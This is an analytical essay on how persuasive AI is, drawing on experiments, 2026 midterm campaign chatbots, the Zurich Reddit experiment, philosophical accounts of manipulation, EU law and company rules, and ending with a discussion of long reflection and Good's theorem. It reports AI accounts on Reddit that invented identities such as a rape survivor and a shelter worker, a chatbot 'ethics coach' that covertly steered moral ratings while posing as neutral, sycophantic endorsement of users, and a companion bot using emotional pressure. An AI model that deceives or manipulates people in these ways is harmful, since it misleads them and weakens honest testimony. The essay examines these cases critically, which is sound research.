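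Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If opinions follow a bell curve, the first shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the second to about the 64th. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were equal to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The open conversation worked about as well as the earlier experiments suggested. Kalla concludes that such experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument. The hidden version could argue only when the policy came up, and most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that opportunities to argue are rare than that hidden arguments fail to persuade. A chatbot arguing for a view about chicken would have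 many more opportunities, because people bring up subjects like what to cook for dinner every day.

People who know they are talking to an AI may also be easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought their partner was a person. Those who knew it was an AI changed their minds more and argued back less, though open deliberation depends on people answering back. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI could not really hold an opinion or had a fixed one, which left little point in trying to change it.

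In two experiments with about 3,200 Americans in total, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning beforehand reduced the AI's persuasive effect by a little under half. But Costello, Pennycook and Rand had found that a warning made little difference when the AI argued against conspiracy theories. Warnings may work better on political questions, or their wording may matter. A general warning could also make people resist good arguments along with bad ones.

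### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns had some reason to expect AI to help them persuade voters in the American midterm elections of November 2026. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that promoted one side in an election. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) reports that these conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do.

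Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns used AI-simulated voters to predict how real ones would respond to ads. Candidates of both parties could also buy chatbots that text voters. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that companies train these bots to sound like the candidate and record what each voter wants, so the campaign can adjust its later messages.

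Few voters replied. In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race earlier in the year, a group supporting Chris Taylor texted more than 1.1 million people and received just over 10,000 replies, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a midterm campaign that heard back from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Of the voters who replied, 10% to 20% kept the conversation going for an hour or more.

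By a rough calculation, a campaign that texts a million people and gets replies from 1.7% of them starts 17,000 conversations. If each worked as well as Kalla's open conversation, about 3,600 people would change their answer, or 0.36% of those texted. If only 15% of those who replied stayed long enough to hear the argument, the number would be about 540. Both figures may be too high, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it and part of the effect would fade before election day, but even a few hundred votes can decide a close local race.

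Tadepalli also looks for effects in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. It also concerns only advertisements, whereas AI did best in the experiments when it could reply to people.

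His explanation is that experiments test persuasion under unusually easy conditions. Participants have agreed to pay attention, and they may not hold their views very strongly. A real canvasser first has to keep the voter from closing the door. Simon makes a similar point about attention and cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is fairly modest, even though generating the AI's text costs almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people.

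In the Forethought article, Linch rates current AI's skill at persuasion between that of a median person and a median professional. That is much lower than the experiments suggest, partly because Linch counts skills such as building relationships and changing what a whole society talks about. Linch gives more weight to the small effects visible in the world than to the experiments, but is only moderately confident. Experiments can also underestimate AI, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting a model use its most effective methods.

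### Who gains from persuasive AI

Some people seek out an AI's opinion, so the AI doesn't have to compete for their attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. She asked Claude which of his rivals to support, and it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. A well-informed friend might have given her the same advice, but would not have been advising millions of other voters at the same time.

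Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. If only some groups can use the best models, the advantage goes to those groups, likely governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns. If everyone can use the best models, the companies that supply them still decide which positions they will argue for. David Rand, who worked on both the 2025 study and the election experiments, told Futurism that companies could change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale".

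Unequal access to AI would make winning a debate weaker evidence of being right. In the first worked example, the advocate had a 30% chance of being right, and debate succeeded 40% of the time for right values and 10% of the time for wrong ones. Suppose only she has a powerful model, and it adds 20 percentage points to her chance of success whether or not she is right. She then wins 60% of the time if she is right and 30% if she is wrong. She wins more than twice as often overall, but the chance that she is right when she wins falls from 63% to 46%. If only the farmers' association has the model, her defeats become weaker evidence that she is wrong.

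The power of companies that supply AI models is harder to judge because it can also protect the truth, as it did when GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. But fact-checking can't settle how much a hen's pain matters, so a company that stopped its model from arguing for one side would be deciding a moral question for its users. It could do this by accident if its staff thought one position too odd to defend. Kalla's result is somewhat reassuring about secretly slanted assistants, though it covers only eight weeks and one economic policy. It is less reassuring about voters who ask an assistant outright what to think.

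Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers £140 an hour, and few small charities could afford many of them. The 2025 study found that a model with ten times the computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive, a smaller gain than the small free model got from choosing among its drafts. A group of animal advocates with one good programmer might therefore nearly match a much richer opponent. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat with little chance of winning a heavily Republican district in West Virginia. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters because they can hold thousands of conversations a day, which his staff could not do.

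If both sides have equally good models, their advantages may largely cancel out, and the merits of each case could matter more again. None of these experiments tested that, because each conversation had only one persuader. The debates between AI models in the previous section are better evidence. Human judges did somewhat better in those debates than with a single adviser, though rhetoric still swayed them.

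Persuasive AI might also leave people better informed. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI should be compared with whatever it replaces, and much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos supplied the chatbot in the Wisconsin race, told Deseret News (2026) that it is "just as much a tool for the voter". A voter can ask it more questions than a leaflet would answer. But Convos trains its chatbots entirely on the candidate's website, remarks and talking points, so voters will have to look elsewhere for the opponent's case.

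## The Zurich experiment on Reddit and the line between persuasion and manipulation

Kalla's chatbot covertly argued for eight weeks with people who had not asked for a debate, and it hardly persuaded them. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The poster awards a "delta" to any reply that leads them to reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted replies there without telling anyone that AI models had written them.

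### The experiment and its results

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous draft, describes the researchers' method. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. AI models wrote 16 drafts for each post, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. An account then published the winner, usually within the hour. The researchers said one of them read every comment before publication to make sure it was harmless.

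| Kind of reply | What the AI used | Share that won a delta (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% (12% to 23%) |
| Personalised | The post and guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% (13% to 25%) |
| Community style | Training on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% (5% to 14%) |
| Human comparison | | 3% (2% to 3%) |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The comparison is rough, because they did not randomly assign people to posts, and many human replies may have been passing remarks, while the AI's replies were the best of 16 drafts. They replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, leaving out posts that were later deleted. If none of the omitted replies won a delta, and the omissions were spread evenly across the three groups, the AI's rates would be about 8%, 8% and 4%, still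 above the human rate.

A delta is also weaker evidence of persuasion than a lasting change of mind would be. Posters came to the forum willing to reconsider, and the researchers did not ask them later what they thought. Chance could explain the difference between personalised and generic replies, so there is little sign that profiling people made the AI more persuasive.

### Real arguments and invented witnesses

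Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive of the AI's comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used another AI model to label 1,532 of them. About 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or nationality. The personal experiences were all invented, since an AI has no such experiences.

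Some comments contained arguments that any reader could check or dispute, whoever wrote them. One was that America's size does not prevent it from having good public transport, because China and Russia run excellent railways across huge territories. Other comments relied on invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, one account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape and another as a Black man criticising Black Lives Matter. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen how talk of "men vs women" hurt the most vulnerable people there.

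### Disclosure and the response

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But the commission replied that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, because they were important and the risks were minimal.

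The commission had expected difficulties. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that the commission had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow all of the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the commission had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers never sought approval for switching to personalised replies. The researchers maintained that the commission had approved their approach.

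Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was making formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

According to the draft, no user ever raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. Reddit's own systems, however, may have flagged some of the accounts. The researchers started with 34 accounts, and Ho reports that within two weeks the posts of 21 were hidden from other users.

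### Consent to research and consent to argument

The researchers said secrecy was necessary because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and real manipulators do not ask permission. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers may study people without their consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth having. They should also tell participants soon afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Hurst thinks researchers should ask whoever looks after a community before studying it, as they would ask a school. She also thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the study too risky to qualify.

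Other researchers have used less deceptive methods. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent and withheld only whether the participant's partner was a person or an AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) told participants they were talking to an AI and corrected its false claims before they left. OpenAI tested its models on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview without posting anything. But the Zurich researchers were right that their method could show how people respond when they do not know they are in an experiment, which these methods cannot.

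The lack of consent was a serious fault in the research, but it does not explain what makes influence manipulative. The animal advocate does not need an ethics committee's approval or her colleague's signed consent to tell him why he should stop eating chicken. If she posted a comment like the railway one, but about hens and under her own name, nobody would have grounds to complain. The remaining question is whether the AI's comments would have been wrong in an ordinary campaign.

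### What the accounts of manipulation imply

The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons. His account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, fits the experiment better than the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, because posters read the replies, thought about them and often answered. People who work in shelters know things that most people do not, so it was sensible to believe someone who claimed to be a shelter worker. A reader who gave proper weight to first-hand experience would be misled by the invented worker because of that good habit.

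If manipulation is trickery, the shelter worker's comment is clearly manipulative, and the railway comment is not, provided its facts are right. But Claudia Mills, also discussed in the encyclopedia, describes a manipulator as someone who treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason is as good as a sound one if it works. The researchers' tournament may have worked this way. If the judging model simply chose the draft most likely to win a delta, truth mattered only when it helped a draft win. The reader of the railway comment would then have received a fair argument that was chosen without regard to its fairness.

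Pressure explains little here because posters lost nothing by withholding a delta, although some may have felt awkward about contradicting a man who said he had been raped.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions, whether or not it involves a false belief. The posters knew that people were trying to change their minds, but not that a single team ran the accounts or that software had guessed their age and politics from their old posts. By this definition, a personalised reply that used those guesses to exploit a weakness could be manipulative even if every word was true. The railway comment hid its source but exploited no obvious weakness, so it is a borderline case.

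*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) applies similar distinctions to AI. It defines rational persuasion as relying on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It also separates harm from the process of persuasion from harm from the outcome. A chatbot that tricked someone into a healthier diet would cause process harm even if the diet helped them. Sound arguments can cause outcome harm if someone acts on them and it turns out badly.

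It can be hard to tell whether a message exploits a bias. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 44% of the comments encouraged readers to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. But they did not label human comments from the same discussions for comparison, and people who argue online also tell vivid stories.

It is also unclear whether an AI without intentions can manipulate anyone. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this problem by defining manipulation as influencing people without regard to whether the method reveals good reasons to them. Under this definition, anyone who sets up a system to try many messages and keep whichever works could be manipulating people, even without wanting to deceive them.

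### Four questions to ask of a campaign

Anne Barnhill, another philosopher discussed in the encyclopedia entry, suggests that people who face a practical problem need not agree on a definition. They can identify the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. For a campaign about values, four questions cover most of the features that matter:

- Does the audience know who is trying to influence it, and to what end?
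- Are the claims true and fairly selected?
- Can the audience check the claims, and answer or refuse without penalty?
- Would the method work as well for a false view?

A campaign that hides its source mainly loses legitimacy. People have little reason to accept how a change of opinion came about if the campaigner hid something that would have made them object. The change may also be less robust, since a poster who learns that the shelter worker never existed may return to the original view.

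Disclosure means revealing what would change how the audience weighs the message. It cannot require a full name, because most Reddit users write under invented ones. But if one organisation runs 13 accounts, for example, their agreement is worth no more than one person's opinion. The Zurich accounts rarely misled people in this way, since their 1,532 archived comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, but another campaign could easily put all of its accounts in the same discussion.

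Disclosing that a speaker is an AI may not be enough either. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while pushing people's moral ratings in a set direction without stating it. The chatbot may have raised good considerations, such as foreseeable harm, but participants who believed it was neutral had no reason to ask what it was leaving out.

False claims can persuade people regardless of what is true, and so can true claims chosen to mislead. But every speaker has to choose what to say and how to say it. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and the choice of words affects how many patients agree to it. Some defenders of such "nudges" argue that, since some influence is inevitable, choosing it deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the analogy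 of a crowded train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other, but a man still may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. An advocate could ask herself whether anything she has left out would change her audience's mind, and if so, she should include it.

An audience that can't check or answer a claim can't correct the speaker's mistakes, so the outcome is less open to correction and in that sense less robust. The outcome is also less legitimate if listeners had no fair chance to object. Posters on r/changemyview could always reply, and they could look up China's railways, but they couldn't check a stranger's account of what he or she had seen in a shelter.

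Asking whether a method would also work for a false view tests only whether its success depends on the view being true. The forum requires every direct reply to challenge the post, so the Zurich system argued against whatever the poster believed, right or wrong. The draft does not report whether the AI won more deltas when it was right, so its success is not evidence that posters ended up with truer opinions. But a method that would also work for a false view is not necessarily manipulative. An accurate and moving film about hens might be an example.

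### The cost to honest speakers

Invented witnesses also make real ones less believable. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots on r/changemyview, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that the experiment also wronged the marginalised groups it impersonated by misrepresenting them.

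Fake accounts can also make real testimony less persuasive. Suppose a reader thinks an egg farm is equally likely to treat its hens badly or well, and a former worker would complain online 60% of the time if the treatment was bad and 20% if it was good. On reading a complaint, the reader should become 75% confident that the treatment is bad. Now suppose half of the accounts that claim to belong to former workers are bots that complain either way. The same complaint should raise the reader's confidence only to 57%. A worker who really saw hens mistreated has lost most of her power to persuade, although she did nothing wrong. The farm's owner benefits, as does anyone else whose conduct only insiders can report.

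The bots cause this harm even if their conclusions are true. If the advocate ran them and was right about hens, she would still weaken the kind of evidence her cause depends on.

### True claims too numerous to check

Suppose the advocate's chatbot openly identifies itself and says only true things, but makes dozens of claims in 15 minutes, as the AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Nobody could check all the claims during the conversation, even though each one is checkable. That weakens the link between persuasion and truth, because a chatbot that included a few false claims would probably be as persuasive.

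A chatbot that makes more claims than its listeners can check is not clearly manipulating them. A reference book does the same without deceiving anyone, though its reader is free to close it and think. The chatbot comes closer to manipulation if its designers chose the pace because listeners could not keep up. On Mills's view, that motive would count against them even if every claim was true. The advocate can avoid the problem by having the chatbot start with its few best reasons, link to the evidence, and let people return the next day. She may persuade fewer people, but those she does persuade will have had time to look for weak points and find them.

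### Tailoring to personal data

Tailoring can help someone reason. If the advocate knows that her colleague worries about money, she might tell him what lentils cost. That fact is relevant, and she could happily explain why she chose it. But tailoring can also exploit a weakness. Susser and colleagues describe a leaked 2017 Facebook document that reportedly explained how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was meant only to show how people express themselves. If the advocate waited until software indicated that her colleague was feeling worthless, and then told him that kind people do not eat chicken, she would probably not want him to know why she sent the message that evening.

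Where the data came from also matters. The colleague told her about his money worries himself, while the Reddit posters never offered their old comments for profiling. Tailored messages are also harder for opponents to answer. The farmers' association can reply to a poster that everyone sees, but not to a million private messages, and no one can notice if those messages contradict each other. A campaign could keep its messages open to scrutiny by publishing every version it sends.

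So far, tailoring seems to have had little effect to weigh against these drawbacks in the Zurich experiment or the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. But both used fairly crude information, and a chatbot that had talked with someone every day for a year would have far more information about that person.

### Attachment to a chatbot

A lonely man might talk every evening to a companion chatbot that he knows is an AI. One night it tells him, accurately, how farms keep hens, and adds that it would feel hurt if he went on eating chicken. He can check the facts and argue, but if he refuses to stop, he may feel that he has damaged his closest relationship.

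The pressure account is meant for cases like this. Withdrawing friendship and sulking are among the encyclopedia entry's opening examples of manipulative tactics. They also show why people need to be able to refuse without penalty, since a man may be able to reply but afraid to. The method would work as well for a false view, so his agreement is almost no evidence about hens, and he might change his mind again if he lost interest in the chatbot.

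Attachment can distort judgment even without threats. Jaidka and Ahmed cite 2025 research by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that AI models endorse users' actions much more often than people do. This endorsement made users more convinced that they were right and less willing to resolve a quarrel. If a chatbot usually agrees with someone, that person may come to trust it enough for it to change their mind later.

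Friendship also helped to spread early Christianity, and few people would call all of that manipulation. But a Christian who befriended a neighbour lived by the rules he recommended, and the neighbour could see what he gave up to follow them, whereas a chatbot that recommends eating lentils gives up nothing. One company could also supply the same companion to millions of people and change the companion's opinions overnight, which no missionary could do through friendship.

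### Manipulation for a good cause

Most philosophers do not think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and a friend who manipulates a woman out of returning to an abusive partner. Both seem justified on balance, though another way would have been better. Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship.

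The Zurich team could also claim good causes. The university said the wider project was about using AI to reduce polarisation, and the researchers wanted to warn people how persuasive bots could be. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated but thought the researchers had meant well.

The interrogator knows that the bomb will kill people, and the woman had already decided to leave. But the advocate gives herself a 30% chance of being right about hens, and her colleague has made no such decision. If she manipulates him because her cause is good, she assumes what an honest argument would have tested. Anyone sincere could use the same excuse, including people whose values are wrong. The excuse is stronger in an emergency, or when rivals are already manipulating the same audience, but a campaign to change what people value usually lasts for decades, which leaves time for argument.

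### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Several conditions must hold together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
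- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission issued guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the ban. The Commission does not regard persuasion as manipulation if its aims are open, its information is relevant and accurate, and people can still judge for themselves. Such persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason. These criteria are close to the first three questions above. The Commission also says the ban can cover a system that has learned manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, which addresses the problem of AI that has no intentions.

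The ban is narrow because it requires significant harm. The Zurich experiment was still running when the ban took effect, and posing as a rape survivor is plainly a deceptive technique. But even if EU law had reached a Swiss research project, it would be hard to show that a decision to award a delta caused anyone significant harm. The same goes for a secret campaign that slightly shifted the values of millions of people. The harms described in the Act's preamble are mainly to people's physical or mental health and their finances. If the advocate is right, a campaign that made people care less about hens might do enormous harm, but almost none of it would be to people.

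Article 50 separately requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This helps disclose the source, but Teng and colleagues' ethics coach could have met such a rule while its aim stayed hidden.

### Rules written by AI companies

Companies have set broader rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which it uses to train Claude, says Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to Susser and colleagues' view of manipulation as hidden influence. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude because it is useful to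 them, not out of compulsion, which addresses some of the dangers of attachment.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also bars them from steering users towards an agenda of their own. In the 2025 editions, this covers psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. The models may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, but not material meant to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups.

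These rules protect the person using the model better than they protect third parties. In the Zurich experiment, the researchers were the users, and the AI misled strangers on Reddit. Anthropic does not count persuasive writing as lying when a user asks for it, and a model that writes one comment may be unable to know where it will appear or under whose name. OpenAI's rule on targeting protects third parties, but only from political manipulation, and it is unclear whether a message about giving up chicken is political. Someone can also avoid both companies' rules by running a freely available model. The Zurich team used one, Meta's Llama 3.1, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

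The standard of accurate and relevant emotion is hardest to apply when people disagree about values. The advocate might ask Claude to help her show her colleague what happens in a slaughterhouse. His horror would be relevant if a hen's pain matters a great deal, and excessive if it hardly matters. Noggle's test of whether an emotion suits the situation has the same difficulty. Claude can make sure that the slaughterhouse is typical and that the farmers' reply is available, but it would have to take a side in the dispute to decide how much horror is accurate.

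## The long reflection and deliberation that may change one's own values

How horrified we should be by a slaughterhouse depends on how much a hen's pain matters. Toby Ord and William MacAskill want humanity to spend far more time on such questions, in what they call the long reflection.

Ord describes the plan in his book *The Precipice*, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). Humanity would first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. It would then reflect on what it wants, and only afterwards try to achieve it. Ord thinks people need enough confidence in their broad aims, though not a complete moral theory, before each step that could lock in much of the future, such as redesigning human biology.

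Ord suggests a long reflection of centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, reproduced in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), mentions tens of thousands of years and names spreading to the stars as a decision that might be worth delaying.

During a long reflection, the animal advocate could keep campaigning and could win laws that later generations were free to repeal, but she could not make her view permanent. If people thought about hens for centuries and concluded that she had been wrong, she or her successors would have to accept it, just as the farmers' association would have to accept a conclusion that she had been right.

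### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before acting never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is some chance that the evidence will change what one does. Torsell (2024) reports in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931.

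The proof compares two sums. Let *P(e)* be the probability of getting evidence *e*, and *V(a, e)* the expected value of act *a* given that evidence.

Acting now: max over *a* of Σ *P(e)* × *V(a, e)*

Looking first: Σ *P(e)* × (max over *a* of *V(a, e)*)

Someone who looks at the evidence before acting can choose the best act for each possible result, or ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway. Her expected value therefore cannot be lower than if she had acted immediately and chosen a single act to cover every result.

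Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 70% chance that a hen's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person (view A) and a 30% chance that it matters far less (view B). If she acts now, she acts on A and has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that a long deliberation would have an 80% chance of pointing to the right view, whichever view that is.

| | Deliberation points to A | Deliberation points to B |
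|---|---|---|
| A is right | 56% | 14% |
| B is right | 6% | 24% |

If she follows the deliberation, she is right in 56% + 24% = 80% of cases. When it points to B, she should be about 63% confident in B, so it makes sense for her to change sides.

A farmer who is 70% sure of B can do the same calculation and also expects to be right 80% of the time after deliberating. Both therefore have a reason to agree to deliberate, though each expects the other to change sides. If they each acted on their present view instead, one of them would certainly be wrong.

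The theorem gives the advocate a reason to listen to a deliberation, but not to promise to obey it. Suppose she is 90% sure of A, and a deliberation that is right 80% of the time favors B. Her confidence in A should fall to about 69%, so she should still act on A. If she always followed the deliberation, she would be right 80% of the time instead of 90%. She should bind herself to the result only if she trusts the process more than her own confidence. Many people probably should, since even very confident participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment were often wrong.

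Bias makes a deliberation less useful. If people enter one hoping to hear that they can go on eating chicken, it might conclude B 90% of the time when B is right, but A only 60% of the time when A is right. An advocate who was 70% sure of A and adopted the deliberation's conclusion would be right 69% of the time, slightly less often than if she had stayed with A.

The theorem also has limits. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls its conclusion false as a general claim and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that evidence is free, but deliberation takes time, and the campaign against slavery will show the harm that delay can do. Another is that the decision maker has exact probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the result does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs or desires, at least on the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide.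 This may apply to an advocate who can only say that her confidence is somewhere between 50% and 90%.

### When deliberation changes what a person cares about

Good's proof also uses a single set of values to score every outcome. That is reasonable if the advocate wants to act on the right view and is unsure which it is. But she may care about hens without thinking of her concern as an estimate of the right view. The same deliberation then has a 38% chance of leaving her indifferent to them, and although she might be content with that afterwards, it would not help the hens. The table counted 24 of those 38 points as corrections of a mistake, but by her current values all 38 are losses. She is certain to act for the hens if she acts now, and has a 62% chance of doing so if she deliberates first.

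Carlsmith's essay on idealized values is largely about how to tell whether a person's values changed because they learned something or because they were brainwashed. In an easy case, a man dotes on a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. If he found out, he would stop caring about its happiness, and he would clearly have learned something. A harder case is a novel that reliably turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it she will think it showed her the truth.

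One possible test for suspect persuasion is whether it would have worked whatever its content. Carlsmith thinks this test counts against some influences but is not decisive. People born in a different town would have grown attached to that one instead, yet few regard such attachment as a trick. A novel, meanwhile, may pass the test because it works only through what it says.

It is also not enough to ask what a person would value if she knew everything. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors and cannot explain why to anyone with an ordinary brain. The alternative is a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The enlarged Carlsmith may have seen something precious, or his values may have become alien to the original Carlsmith. A person might also end up with different values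 if she learned the same facts in a different order.

The advocate could instead use the standards of reflection she holds today, but these may conflict, and she may be wrong about them too. Asking which standards she would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would endorse the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that no imagined future self has authority over a person until that person decides to grant it. For the advocate, then, joining a long reflection is partly a choice about who to become, which she can't settle by calculation.

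In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks how people should decide when a choice will change their values. In one example, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her current values, or a police officer. The police job would frustrate her as she is now, but it would probably lead her to value conformity, and she would then be slightly happier in it than in conservation.

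Pettigrew answers that a person is a group of selves, past, present and future. In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (2023), he compares the present self to the head of a university department. The job rotates, and whoever holds it may give some extra weight to their own projects but owes something to their colleagues. He thinks a decision should combine the values of all the selves, with weights that depend on the case.

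Suppose the advocate gives equal weight to her present values and the values she will hold after deliberating. If she comes to accept B, an outcome that follows B scores 0 by her present values and 1 by her later ones, so it scores 0.5 overall. Deliberating is then worth 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.81, compared with 1 for acting now. The loss from deliberating is 0.19, half what it would be if she counted only her present values.

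The result is different for someone who already wants to change. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness in everything but wishes he were a little more open to frivolity, and expects to become so by seeing more of his friend Gail. Similarly, an advocate might care about hens but also want to hold whatever values survive honest argument. If that want is strong enough, losing her concern for hens in a fair debate could count as a success by her present values.

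MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their essay for Forethought, call this wanting to do good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. People who want good *de re* want some particular thing, such as the safety of hens, and would still want it if they learned that something else was better. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people are closer to wanting good *de re*. If asked what a wiser version of themselves would conclude, most would find the idea confusing, expect no change, or regard the wiser version as an unappealing stranger.

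An advocate who doesn't want her values to change might try to bind her later self. People do this with living wills, and Pettigrew discusses a vegetarian who asks carers to keep her vegetarian even if she develops dementia and begins asking for meat. He is reluctant to let the earlier self's wishes prevail, because dementia may damage a person's beliefs about what will happen without making her new desires any less her own. He makes a partial exception where earlier selves made sacrifices that benefit the later one, such as saving the estate that the later self wants to give away. An animal charity whose founders forbade their successors to change its aims would be much like the vegetarian. The founders' sacrifices may earn them some say over how the charity spends their money, but hardly a veto over what their successors come to believe.

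### Whether reflection leads to the same values

The advocate would have less to fear from deliberation if everyone who reflected well came to hold the same values. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would happen, even with good conditions and very capable AI advisers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think present agreement is weak evidence that people's values would converge after reflection. People with very different values all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer can both support curing malaria. Given far greater technological power, the first might turn lives into uniform bliss in which hardly any preferences remain, which would appall the second. They compare reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten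 metres, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart.

Past moral progress is not much better evidence, because whichever values had become dominant, the people who held them would see history as moving towards the truth.

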